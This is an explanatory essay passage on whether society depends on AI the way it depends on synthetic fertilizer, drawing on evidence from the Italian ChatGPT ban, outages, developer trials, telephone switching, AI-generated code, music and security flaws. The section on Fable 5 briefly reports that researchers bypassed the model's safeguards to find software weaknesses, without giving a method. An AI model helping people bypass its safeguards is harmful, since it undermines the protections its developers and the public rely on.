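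3. **Nothing else can supply it at that volume.** Older methods, competing technologies and imports all count as alternatives.
4. **The commitments shrink more slowly than a withdrawal would come.** Otherwise R would fall below F before the technology was gone.

The fourth condition makes the speed of withdrawal part of the definition. Suppose R is 75, F is 52 and people can reduce their commitments by 3 a year. If the technology disappears in two years, R will still be 69, and people will be short by 17. If they phase it out over eight years, R will have fallen to 51 and they will have enough. The society therefore depends on the technology if it loses it suddenly, but not if it can plan to phase it out slowly.

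Fertilizer clearly meets the first condition, although some of it only supports heavy meat-eating or replaces nitrogen that better techniques could save.

Synthetic fertilizer meets the second condition more fully than almost any other technology because people who are already alive need food, and a society cannot cancel that commitment the way a company can cancel a contract. Livestock farms and cities far from cropland are also lasting commitments, though people could change them over time.

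Whether the third condition holds depends on what counts as an alternative. Green ammonia could eventually replace ammonia made from natural gas, so the scale of ammonia use does not make the world dependent on the gas. Legumes and recycling could replace the Haber-Bosch process itself only if people also changed their diets or farmers lost much less nitrogen.

Fertilizer meets the fourth condition if ammonia production stops suddenly, because people could not change their farms and diets in time. If production ended over several decades, countries with plenty of land might manage the change, but crowded ones such as Bangladesh and Egypt would probably still be short of food unless they could import it cheaply.

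## What happened when people lost access to AI

People have lost access to AI tools several times since 2023, through a government ban, technical failures, an export order and experiments in which they agreed to do without them. These events offer some evidence of how well people can manage without AI, much as unfertilized plots show how well crops grow without fertilizer. But none of the losses lasted longer than about four weeks, and most users could turn to another tool.

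Where researchers measured output, it usually fell only slightly or briefly. In the largest study, Italian software developers produced about 6 percent less during a four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023, though another study of the same ban found no overall drop. By 2026, many developers did not want to work without AI, which made its effect harder to measure.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for how OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, collected personal data to train its models. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and restored access on 28 April, after responding to the authority's concerns. Developers in neighbouring countries could still use ChatGPT, so the ban created a natural experiment.

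Researchers studied the ban's effects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it keeps a public, time-stamped record of work on open projects. They used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose Italian developers make 100 changes to their code in a typical week before the ban and 97 during it, while French developers go from 100 to 103. If the Italians' output would otherwise have risen by 3 as well, the ban's estimated effect is a loss of 6 changes a week. The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two groups' output had changed by similar amounts before the ban.

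While the ban was still in force, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian developers' output had fallen by around 50 percent for two business days and then recovered. They measured output by releases, the finished versions of programs that developers publish for others to install. On an average day 2.4 percent of the developers published a release, and the ban reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among developers who listed an employer or another organisation. Broader measures of developers' activity showed no clear change, so the 50 percent figure does not mean that they did half as much work. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks also rose, and Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that developers had lost time setting them up.

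Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced these results with a study of more than 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it began and found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of work. Experienced developers resolved somewhat fewer bug reports and requests. Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely than before to do some productive work on each of the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes they proposed.

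Beginners may have gained from losing access because ChatGPT had been giving them wrong answers and they could not spot the errors. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite an experiment in which ChatGPT got 52 percent of 517 programming questions wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted beginners.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for beginners. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four weeks during it and four weeks after, counting new projects, saved code changes and proposals to add code. Italian output fell by 6.4 percent during the ban, then returned to about its earlier level. The newest quarter of users produced 15.2 percent less, while the others showed no significant change. Italians also took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages, though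 the evidence for this is weaker.

The 6.4 percent depends partly on which weeks serve as the baseline. Bonabi and colleagues also estimated Italian output week by week, relative to the last week before the ban:

| Week of the ban | Change in Italian output |
|---|---|
| First | −7.9% |
| Second | −2.9% |
| Third | −0.7% |
| Fourth | −7.4% |

Only the estimates for the first and fourth weeks differ from zero by more than chance would easily explain. The loss averages about 4 percent when compared with the last four weeks before the ban. It looks larger when compared with all eight weeks before the ban, because Italian output had been slightly higher in the first weeks of the study.

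### Why the Italian studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues argue that a four-day window is too short, because software takes weeks to design, write and test. This cannot be the whole explanation, because they also estimate a drop of almost 8 percent in the first week, which covers the same days in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change.

The two teams also measured work differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a developer did anything productive on a given day, so someone who saved two changes instead of ten counted as equally active. They report broadly similar results when they count the actions, though. The studies also used different comparison countries and defined beginners differently, so beginners made up about half of the developers in one study and a quarter in the other. Both teams judged experience by the age of a GitHub account, which is imprecise because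 a veteran programmer can open a new account. None of these differences clearly explains why beginners gained in one study and lost in the other.

The researchers also disagree about what Italians could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues point out that neither had launched in Europe. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types. Output fell by 5.2 percent on projects in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 percent on projects in other languages. The difference could be due to chance, and Bonabi and colleagues conclude that few developers switched to Copilot.

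Some Italians kept using ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, so both studies probably understate the effect of losing access completely. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reviews the ban alongside other natural experiments with coding assistants and finds that they suggest modest overall gains from AI, with large differences between beginners and experts.

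Investors expected more serious consequences. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI lost about 9 percent relative to less exposed ones during the ban. A share price reflects expected profits over many years, including the risk that a ban will last or that other bans will follow, so the drop does not measure how much work the ban prevented in April 2023.

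The GitHub studies measure changes in output, but they cannot show whether anyone went without something they needed. Volunteers do much of the work on open projects, and they can usually write less code in a given month without breaking a contract.

The Italian results are also a poor guide to what a similar ban would do now, because they come from an early stage of the technology. In April 2023 a programmer would type a question into ChatGPT and copy the answer into a project. By late 2025 many developers were giving whole tasks to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which write and edit the code.

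### Outages and share trading

ChatGPT outages are also natural experiments, because they interrupt everyone's work at once and usually without warning. Finance researchers have used them because stock exchanges record every trade. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* that trading volume falls significantly during outages, especially in the shares of companies that have just published news. Prices also move less, which suggests that fewer well-informed investors are trading.

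Small investors show the same pattern. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) compared five-minute periods inside and outside AI outages and found that small investors traded 5.6 percent less by volume and made 6.3 percent fewer trades during outages. The effect remained when outages shorter than half an hour and days with company news were excluded.

These drops are good evidence that investors use ChatGPT when deciding what to buy and sell, but weak evidence that they depend on it. An investor can wait an hour and place the same order, or read the company's announcement without help. The exchanges stayed open, and more than 90% of small investors' trading continued.

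### Developers who would rather not work without AI

A randomized trial can avoid the need to find a comparable country. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran one with experienced open-source developers in early 2025. The developers listed their tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

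METR began a second trial with better tools in August 2025. More developers refused to take part than in the first trial because they did not want to do half their work without AI (METR, 2026). Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

A hypothetical example shows how leaving tasks out of a trial can distort its result. A developer has ten tasks. Five of them take 10 hours each by hand and 9 with AI, and the other five take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. Doing all ten takes 150 hours without AI and 55 with it, a saving of 63 percent. But the developer dreads spending 20 hours on a task that takes 2 with AI, so submits only the first five to the trial. The measured saving is then only 10 percent.

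METR's data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks suggest that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for developers who had been in the first trial and by 4 percent for new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have saved no time. METR thinks they are probably too low and is changing the study's design. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took.

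METR had cut its rate from $150 an hour to $50, so some developers may have objected to the pay as much as to the conditions. METR nevertheless concluded from its interviews that developers declined mainly because they expected more from AI than before.

The refusals do not show that these developers had forgotten how to program. They had a median of ten years' experience, so most must have learned before AI could write useful code. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. A person used to Ubers can still walk, but will make fewer trips in a day. If a developer really needs 20 hours for a task that takes two with AI, they still know how to do it but have much more work to do.

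### Four days without language models

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked heavy users in South Korea to give up ChatGPT and similar tools for four consecutive working days. They recruited eleven people and dropped one who broke the rules. Six of the remaining ten were students, and the others were a disc jockey, content creator, junior developer and private English teacher. Participants wrote at least five diary entries a day and gave an interview afterwards.

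Some participants postponed work until the four days were over, and others gave up tasks such as organising information. The English teacher was surprised by how long it took to find materials, and either rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. Participants disliked asking colleagues for help because they felt it would be a burden, but two found people more helpful than the software.

Participants also lowered their standards. A graduate student who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor decided that they did not have to be perfect. Her usual emails were evidently better than they needed to be, so she lost little by letting their quality drop. The teacher who worked overtime apparently could not do less, because there were lessons to prepare.

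Some participants lacked the skill to do their work without AI, as well as the time. An undergraduate said she would not have joined the study during a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. "I don't think I can do it at all," she said, and she had little wish to learn. The junior developer said he could not even catch a bug. Lessons could help both of them, but would not solve the teacher's lack of time.

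Participants also understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves, and they felt more strongly that it was theirs. Even so, many thought they would have to keep using AI because everyone around them did. Kulveit and colleagues describe this competitive pressure, which one person cannot escape by practising more.

Ten people are too few to estimate how common any of these reactions is, and the researchers chose them because they relied heavily on AI. The diaries record how the work felt but not how much each person finished. Participants also knew when they would get their tools back, so it made sense to put work off. A worker who had lost the tools permanently would have had more reason to learn another method or drop the task.

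### Three services down at once

Users who lose one AI service can normally switch to another. That became difficult on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed on the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to go down together.

Claude and Grok began to fail shortly after 9:25 a.m. in New York, and ChatGPT followed at 10:43. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' records and found that problems at all three overlapped for 93 minutes, though some people could still use at least one of them during that time. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI's first fault shut out only some users, and the company fixed it after 34 minutes but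 then recorded a second period of errors. Claude recovered at 12:16 p.m., and Grok's outage lasted more than three and a half hours.

OpenAI blamed its outage on a routing error and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, while SpaceXAI reported a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the partners who use its computers. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, so the failures of Claude and Grok may have been connected. Some users also suspected that people switching from Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. None of the companies has confirmed a common cause.

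If either explanation is right, rival services would be less reliable substitutes than they appear. Two services that share a data centre can fail together, and a service with enough capacity for its own customers may not have enough for everyone else's. When Gulf fertilizer exports stopped in 2026, China had spare urea to sell. An AI company would similarly need idle computers to take on a rival's customers.

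The coding tool Cursor relies on models from several other companies, and it still had trouble that morning because of the faults at Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*. Ticong adds that a business whose software connects to a single provider cannot switch to another automatically unless its engineers have prepared for it. Some Gemini users also reported problems, but Google did not confirm a general outage, so many people could probably still use at least one large service.

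The outage-tracking website Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT. That indicates how many people complained, but not how much work they lost or whether they caught up that afternoon. Researchers could look for lost work in GitHub's records, as they did in Italy. They would have far more activity to examine, since monthly commits doubled to 2.9 billion between April and August, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026).

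### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government order caused the longest interruption of 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

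The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that all of the company's other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find weaknesses in software. In Anthropic's tests, other models, including several older and weaker ones, could identify the same weaknesses, but the company still trained a new filter to block the technique. The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic's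 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The suspension of Fable 5 lasted almost three weeks, but it provides little evidence about dependence on AI. The model had been public for only three days, too short for many customers to hire fewer staff, sign contracts or promise work that only this model could deliver. They could return to what they had used the week before or switch to a competitor. They were in a similar position to a farmer who loses a new brand of fertilizer and buys last year's brand instead.

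The case does show that a government can take one of the most advanced models away from the public within hours. The company disagreed with the order but complied. The order would have been much harder to carry out if it had covered every model, or if customers had built their businesses around this one for several years. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt the release of new models, but even then people would have kept the ones they already had.

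### Backlogs and longer losses

A short loss of access can go almost unnoticed even where people depend heavily on AI to sustain their volume of work. If a team completes 10 tasks a day with AI and 4 without it, it can finish 50 tasks in a five-day week with AI and 20 without. If it has promised its clients 40, it could not keep that promise through a full week without AI, but it would still finish 44 tasks if it lost access for one day.

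If the team loses AI for one day, it still finishes 44 tasks that week and misses no deadline. If it loses AI for four weeks, it falls behind by 20 tasks a week and builds a backlog of 80. Once access returns, it can do 10 extra tasks a week, so it needs another eight weeks to catch up. If AI never returns, the backlog grows until the team hires more people or breaks its promises. The gap between required output and fallback capacity is the same in all three cases, but it isn't visible when the loss lasts only a day.

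The effects are similarly delayed when farmers stop using fertilizer, because nitrogen left in the soil supports the first harvest. In an office, spare time, flexible deadlines and work that can wait delay the effects of losing AI. The Korean participants used all three during their four days without it.

Short losses can also make dependence look worse than it is. Nobody hires or retrains staff because of a 93-minute outage, and few would for a four-day experiment. Over a year, a company could recruit, simplify its work and teach people the skills they lacked. It could then do more without AI, just as a farm could grow more without synthetic fertilizer if the farmer had time to establish clover.

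The effects also depend on how many people lose access. When one company's AI fails, its customers can switch to a competitor. When a whole country loses access, its companies can buy services from abroad, as Sri Lanka bought rice. A worldwide loss would remove both options, but nothing close to that has happened so far.

A more useful trial would take AI away from whole teams for several months and record both their output and the commitments they missed. It would be hard to run. METR has considered assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, but expects that even more developers would decline to take part. It proposes several other ideas, including shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay. Volunteers would be easier to find for these, but the trials would end before much of a backlog could build up.

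## Output that depends on AI for its present volume

AI has never been unavailable long enough to show whether people could manage without the volume of work it makes possible. Researchers can instead examine particular services, comparing what AI adds with what people could supply without it and identifying who would be affected by any shortfall.

AI has greatly increased the amount of code and music that people publish, but few people use the extra apps or listen to the extra songs. The case for needing AI is stronger in computer security, because attackers use it too. Telephone switching, an older example, shows that a service can grow too large for its workers to run, even when their skill is easy to teach.

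### Telephone switching

In early telephone networks, operators connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In cities, one operator usually took the caller's request and a second rang the recipient's telephone. At peak times, the first could handle 200 to 300 calls an hour and the second 800 to 1,000, according to Feigenbaum and Gross's *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021).

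Telephone operators' work became harder as the network grew. A network of n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and just over a billion for 45,000. Operators in large cities had to learn more exchange names and reach more positions on the switchboard, so AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, had to add staff faster than it gained customers. By the 1920s it was the country's largest employer, and more than half its workers were operators. One observer warned in 1930 that it would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

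AT&T was by then replacing operators with automatic switches. A caller's dial sent electrical pulses that moved the switches until they completed the circuit. Almon Strowger had invented the system in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, and it installed its last in 1978. Its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators. In the cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied, the drop was smaller, nearly half, because operators still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls.

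Between 1902 and 1937 the number of calls grew about sixfold and the industry's workforce about fivefold, so companies met most of the growth by hiring. These early figures don't show that manual switching had reached its limit. In 1930 there were nearly 190,000 operators, and 32 percent of AT&T's network used dial. If dial halved the staff needed on that part of the network, connecting every call by hand would have taken about 226,000 operators. AT&T could probably have hired the other 36,000, especially if it had relaxed its narrow hiring rules.

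If telephone calls had kept growing at the same rate until 1978, there would have been about eight times as many as in 1937, and connecting them by hand would have taken roughly 1.8 million operators. A country of more than 200 million people could have supplied that many, but only by taking them from other work and charging more for calls. The number of calls such a service could handle without automation depends on how many workers people are willing to give up elsewhere. Farmers without synthetic fertilizer face a stricter limit, because extra workers cannot create more land for legumes.

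Most of those workers would already have had other jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that dial service did not reduce overall employment among later generations of young women, because clerical and service jobs grew. But the operators who lost their jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid work or not working ten years later.

AT&T had also rebuilt its business around the machines, with new handsets, telephone numbers, directories and ways of billing. Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to explain why this delayed automation. In the model, machines reduce the cost of each task, but connected tasks also cost less when they use the same technology. With made-up values, the cost of switching a call and billing for it might be

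cost = 1 − 0.15m − 0.20c

where m is the number of tasks done by machine, and c is 1 if both tasks use the same technology and 0 if they don't.

| Switching | Billing | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | By hand | 0.80 |
| By machine | By hand | 0.85 |
| By machine | By machine | 0.50 |
| By hand | By machine | 0.85 |

Automating only the switching raises the cost, so the company waits until it can change both. Partly reversing the change is also expensive. Once the company has automated everything, returning only the switching to operators costs 0.85, compared with 0.80 before any automation. Fallback capacity can therefore shrink even if nobody has forgotten how to do the work.

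### More code than finished software

Researchers have measured AI's effect on the volume of output most closely in software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. It compared developers who had begun using an AI tool with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

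Tools that complete code as a programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent. But the increase was much smaller for finished products:

| Measure of output | Output with all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without them |
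|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Proposals to add code to a project | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding when a program is ready. They describe each stage of production with a formula that combines what arrives from the previous stage, X, with human effort, H. With the values that best fit their data on code completion, the output of a stage is

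Y = (0.75X⁻³ + 0.25H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, doubling the supply of code while people work no harder raises Y by 43 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise Y by 59 percent, because people could not check it any faster. The researchers call the formula highly stylised, and they expect the limit to ease as AI takes over more of the later stages.

If developers lost AI and returned to their earlier output, these figures imply that commits would fall by roughly 64 percent but releases by only about 23 percent. Fallback capacity would be about 77 percent of the present number of releases, and people would depend on AI by scale only if they needed more releases than that.

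So far there is little sign that consumers need the extra output AI makes possible. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet Demirer and colleagues found that total use of each month's new apps in their first three months was flat or falling in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025.

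But app stores are only part of the market, and the study does not cover programs that companies write for their own use, where AI may be doing more of the necessary work. People may also need time to find good new apps among so many others. Developers may adopt AI just as they start a busy project, which would make AI's effect on output look larger than it is, although the researchers checked for this in several ways.

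### Who can maintain the code

Software needs repairs and changes for as long as people use it, so people could depend on AI to maintain existing code even if nobody needed new programs at the present rate. Suppose ten developers can maintain a million lines of code without AI, and with AI their company's programs grow to three million. If customers rely on half of that code, the team must maintain 1.5 million lines. Without AI it could maintain only two-thirds of them, even if every developer still had the skill to repair any part.

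An early experiment found that AI did not make code harder for people to take over. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) asked developers to add a feature to a web application, some with AI and some without. New developers then extended that code without AI. They took about as long, and produced code of similar quality, whether or not the original developer had used AI. The 151 participants were nearly all professionals, but the experiment took place in late 2024, before agents that could write whole programs were common.

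Developers may understand code less well when they did not write it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 people write one short program unaided and another with a chatbot, then planted errors in both. In the code they had written unaided, participants found 11 percent more of the errors and worked 20 percent faster. Those who had relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less well. Each program was a single small function, so the gap could be larger in a system with thousands of files.

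People still appear to do most of the maintenance on code written by AI agents. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tracked 508 files that agents had created in 100 projects before August 2025, and found that people made 83 percent of the later changes. That figure is probably too high, because the study credited a change to AI only when it came from an agent's own account, and developers often save an agent's work under their own names.

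The files written by AI also received about half as many changes in their first month as files written by people. The AI-written files may have needed fewer fixes, or developers may have avoided code they found hard to understand.

The amount of neglected code seems to be growing. GitClear, a company that analyses code, examined 623 million changes made between 2023 and 2026. It found that duplicated code had increased by 81 percent from the level before AI tools spread, while updates to code more than a year old had fallen by 74 percent, according to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026). Duplication adds to maintenance because a developer who finds an error in one copy must find and correct the other copies too.

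AI does not fully solve the problem of maintaining AI-written code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reports that coding agents completed up to 13.1 percent fewer tasks when building on code from other agents than on human code. If maintaining AI-written code takes more AI, giving up AI will become harder as the code accumulates.

Some developers now publish programs that they could not have written alone. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) followed 5,346 developers who began using Claude Code. In the month they started, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Quispe and Xu call this "a production frontier, not a skill frontier". Some of the increase may have come from developers who adopted Claude Code because they had already planned a project in an unfamiliar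 language.

A developer who knows only Python and uses AI to write and publish a program in Rust has lost no skill, but could not maintain the program without AI. Other people know Rust, so the program's users would be stuck only if there were too few Rust programmers. Practitioners quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) think AI both causes such gaps in understanding and can close them by explaining unfamiliar code. A team that expected to lose access to AI could first use it to learn how its code works.

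### Music that few people play

AI's share of new music is much larger than its share of listening. In October 2026, the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). These tracks made up only 1 to 3 percent of plays. In 2025, up to 85 percent of plays of AI-generated tracks were faked, usually to collect royalties. If that figure still holds, genuine plays of these tracks make up less than half a percent of all plays on Deezer.

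Deezer helps keep the figure low by leaving AI tracks out of its recommendations. It also sells its tool for detecting them, so it has an interest in showing that they are a problem. Real people play some of this music, often without knowing it. Deezer (2026) found that 57 percent of users had fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while 74 percent of streaming users in a survey thought they had none.

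But listeners who can't tell AI music from human music should find human recordings just as good, and there are plenty of those. In April, Deezer received almost 75,000 AI tracks a day, 44 percent of the total, according to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). That leaves about 95,000 other tracks a day, on top of everything musicians had already recorded. In July, Deezer announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for several months, according to Belfiore's *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (2026), and few people would miss them.

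AI could still reduce society's capacity to make music without it by driving musicians out of work. A study by an international federation of authors' societies, cited by Deezer, estimated that nearly a quarter of creators' income would be at risk by 2028. Fewer people might then learn to play or record professionally. The loss of those skills would make society more dependent on AI for new music, though listeners would still have a century of recordings.

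### Defence against AI-assisted attacks

The case for needing the volume that AI provides is stronger in computer security. Companies and researchers list newly discovered security flaws in a public catalogue so that users can repair their systems. By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports another count of 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the flaws found in 2026 to searches with AI.

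Individual companies report even steeper increases. Oracle repaired 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier. Google repaired 433 in an update to the Chrome browser, compared with 11 in a similar update the year before, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Google itself had found 401 of the 433.

If people without AI could find about as many flaws as were found in 2025, their fallback capacity would be roughly half of present output. This estimate is rough because some researchers already used AI in 2025, and because part of this year's increase comes from organisations adding old flaws to the catalogue (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026).

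Defenders don't need to repair every flaw at once, because attackers use only a few of them. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4 percent and says it has been stable, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). But the total number of flaws doubled, so the number attackers use also roughly doubled, from 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. The American government's list of exploited flaws showed no rise by July. But by 27 November officials had added 324 flaws, compared with 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

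Attackers have also become faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. In one case, someone tried to exploit a flaw in a refrigeration controller 1 hour and 40 minutes after it appeared in the American database. French investigators had found controllers of the same make among the equipment compromised in the sabotage of refrigerators at about 700 supermarkets, so a security failure can affect the food supply.

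AI finds software flaws faster than people can repair them. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos. In June an international association of security teams told software maintainers to expect roughly twice as much work. In January the maintainer of curl, a widely used free program for transferring files, stopped paying rewards for reports of flaws because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team.

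Hendrix and Faler write that the rush to repair flaws may have caused some of the outages that hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority in mid-November.

Switches reduced the number of operators telephone companies needed, but AI has so far increased the demand for people who can repair software. The contractors at one bank show that organisations cannot meet the present demand with AI alone, but they are too little evidence to estimate how many people the world would need to defend its computers without AI.

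How much security work people need also depends on what attackers can do. Suppose that with AI, attackers find 100 usable flaws a month and defenders find and repair 100, and that without AI both numbers are 50.

| Who uses AI | Flaws attackers find | Flaws defenders can repair | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 100 | None |
| Attackers only | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Neither | 50 | 50 | None |

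Defenders in this example depend on AI only while attackers have it. A worldwide agreement to give it up would restore the balance between the two, but criminals would have a strong incentive to break it. Organisations can also reduce the work they need done. In June the American cybersecurity agency dropped its fixed deadlines for repairs and told organisations to begin with flaws attackers were already using and machines exposed to the internet. Owners of the refrigeration controllers can disconnect them from the internet, and may have to anyway, because the manufacturer stopped issuing repairs in March.

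### Which cases amount to dependence by scale

The table applies the four conditions for dependence by scale to each case.

| Case | Real need | Lasting commitments | No other source at that volume | Commitments shrink too slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic telephone switching by the 1970s | Yes, for emergency and business calls | Yes, offices and households arranged around cheap calls | Probably, unless callers paid for many more operators | Yes, in a sudden withdrawal |
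| Software written with AI | Unclear for new apps, likely for some business systems | Growing, as code accumulates | Partly, since people could still produce most releases | Possibly, if companies must maintain the extra code |
| AI-generated music | No | Very few | No, human recordings are plentiful | No |
| Finding and repairing security flaws | Yes | Yes, since hospitals, banks and shops run on software | Probably, while attackers use AI | Yes, in a sudden withdrawal |

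Only telephone switching and computer security come close to meeting all four conditions. This judgement relies on an assumed growth in calls after 1937 for telephones and on less than two years of data for security. Security would also meet the third condition less clearly if organisations could protect themselves by repairing only the few flaws that attackers use.

### Food and other needs

The main objection to comparing AI with fertilizer is that people die without food, whereas losing a music service or a coding assistant only leaves them worse off. Societies also ran without today's AI only a few years ago, and most of the people who ran them are still working. Their experience is direct evidence that societies could manage without it again. Nobody has comparable evidence that a world of eight billion people could manage without synthetic nitrogen.

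Smil made a similar distinction in 1999, when he contrasted ammonia synthesis with other inventions and wrote that the world "might be better off without Microsoft and CNN". He was probably right that another company could have done what Microsoft did. In 2026, though, organisations would find it hard to remove the software they have built their work around. About 90 percent of the largest American companies use the programming language Java, for example, according to figures cited by Hendrix and Faler. People might have been just as happy if the world had never had so much software, but that does not mean they could give it up now.

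That people recently lived without AI is a strong objection today, but it may weaken. In 1920, seven years after the Oppau plant opened, the world could still have fed itself without synthetic nitrogen. It became dependent later, as the population grew and people ate more. Similarly, managing without AI in 2022 shows only that people could meet the needs they had then, not the commitments they may have in 2040.

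Such commitments can form even if AI does not feed people directly. Suppose AI raises a country's output from 100 to 120, and the government collects 30 percent of output in taxes. Revenue rises from 30 to 36, and the government promises 34 in pensions, care and interest on its debt. If the country then gives up AI and output returns to 100, revenue falls back to 30 and the government is short by 4, even if the country's workers are all as skilled as before.

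A government can lower pensions, raise taxes or agree with its creditors to repay less. But some of the money it has promised is for bodily needs, and an old person who cannot wash or eat without help needs a carer as well as a pension.

Care for the old could come to depend on AI if AI frees workers from other jobs to become carers. In a country with 100 workers, for example, 20 might look after the old while 80 do everything else. If the population ages and the country needs 30 carers, AI could let 70 people do the work of 80, so that ten can move into care. If AI then disappeared, the country would have to either leave some old people without help or give up an eighth of its other work. A return to manual telephone switching would likewise have taken people out of other jobs.

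The argument about debt, pensions and care is still conjecture. The evidence suggests that what it describes has not yet happened through the software industry, since AI has added far more code than products people use. The evidence is more direct in security, where the number of known flaws has doubled and attackers are using more of them. But AI created part of the need for AI in security by helping attackers and by finding flaws faster than people could repair them.

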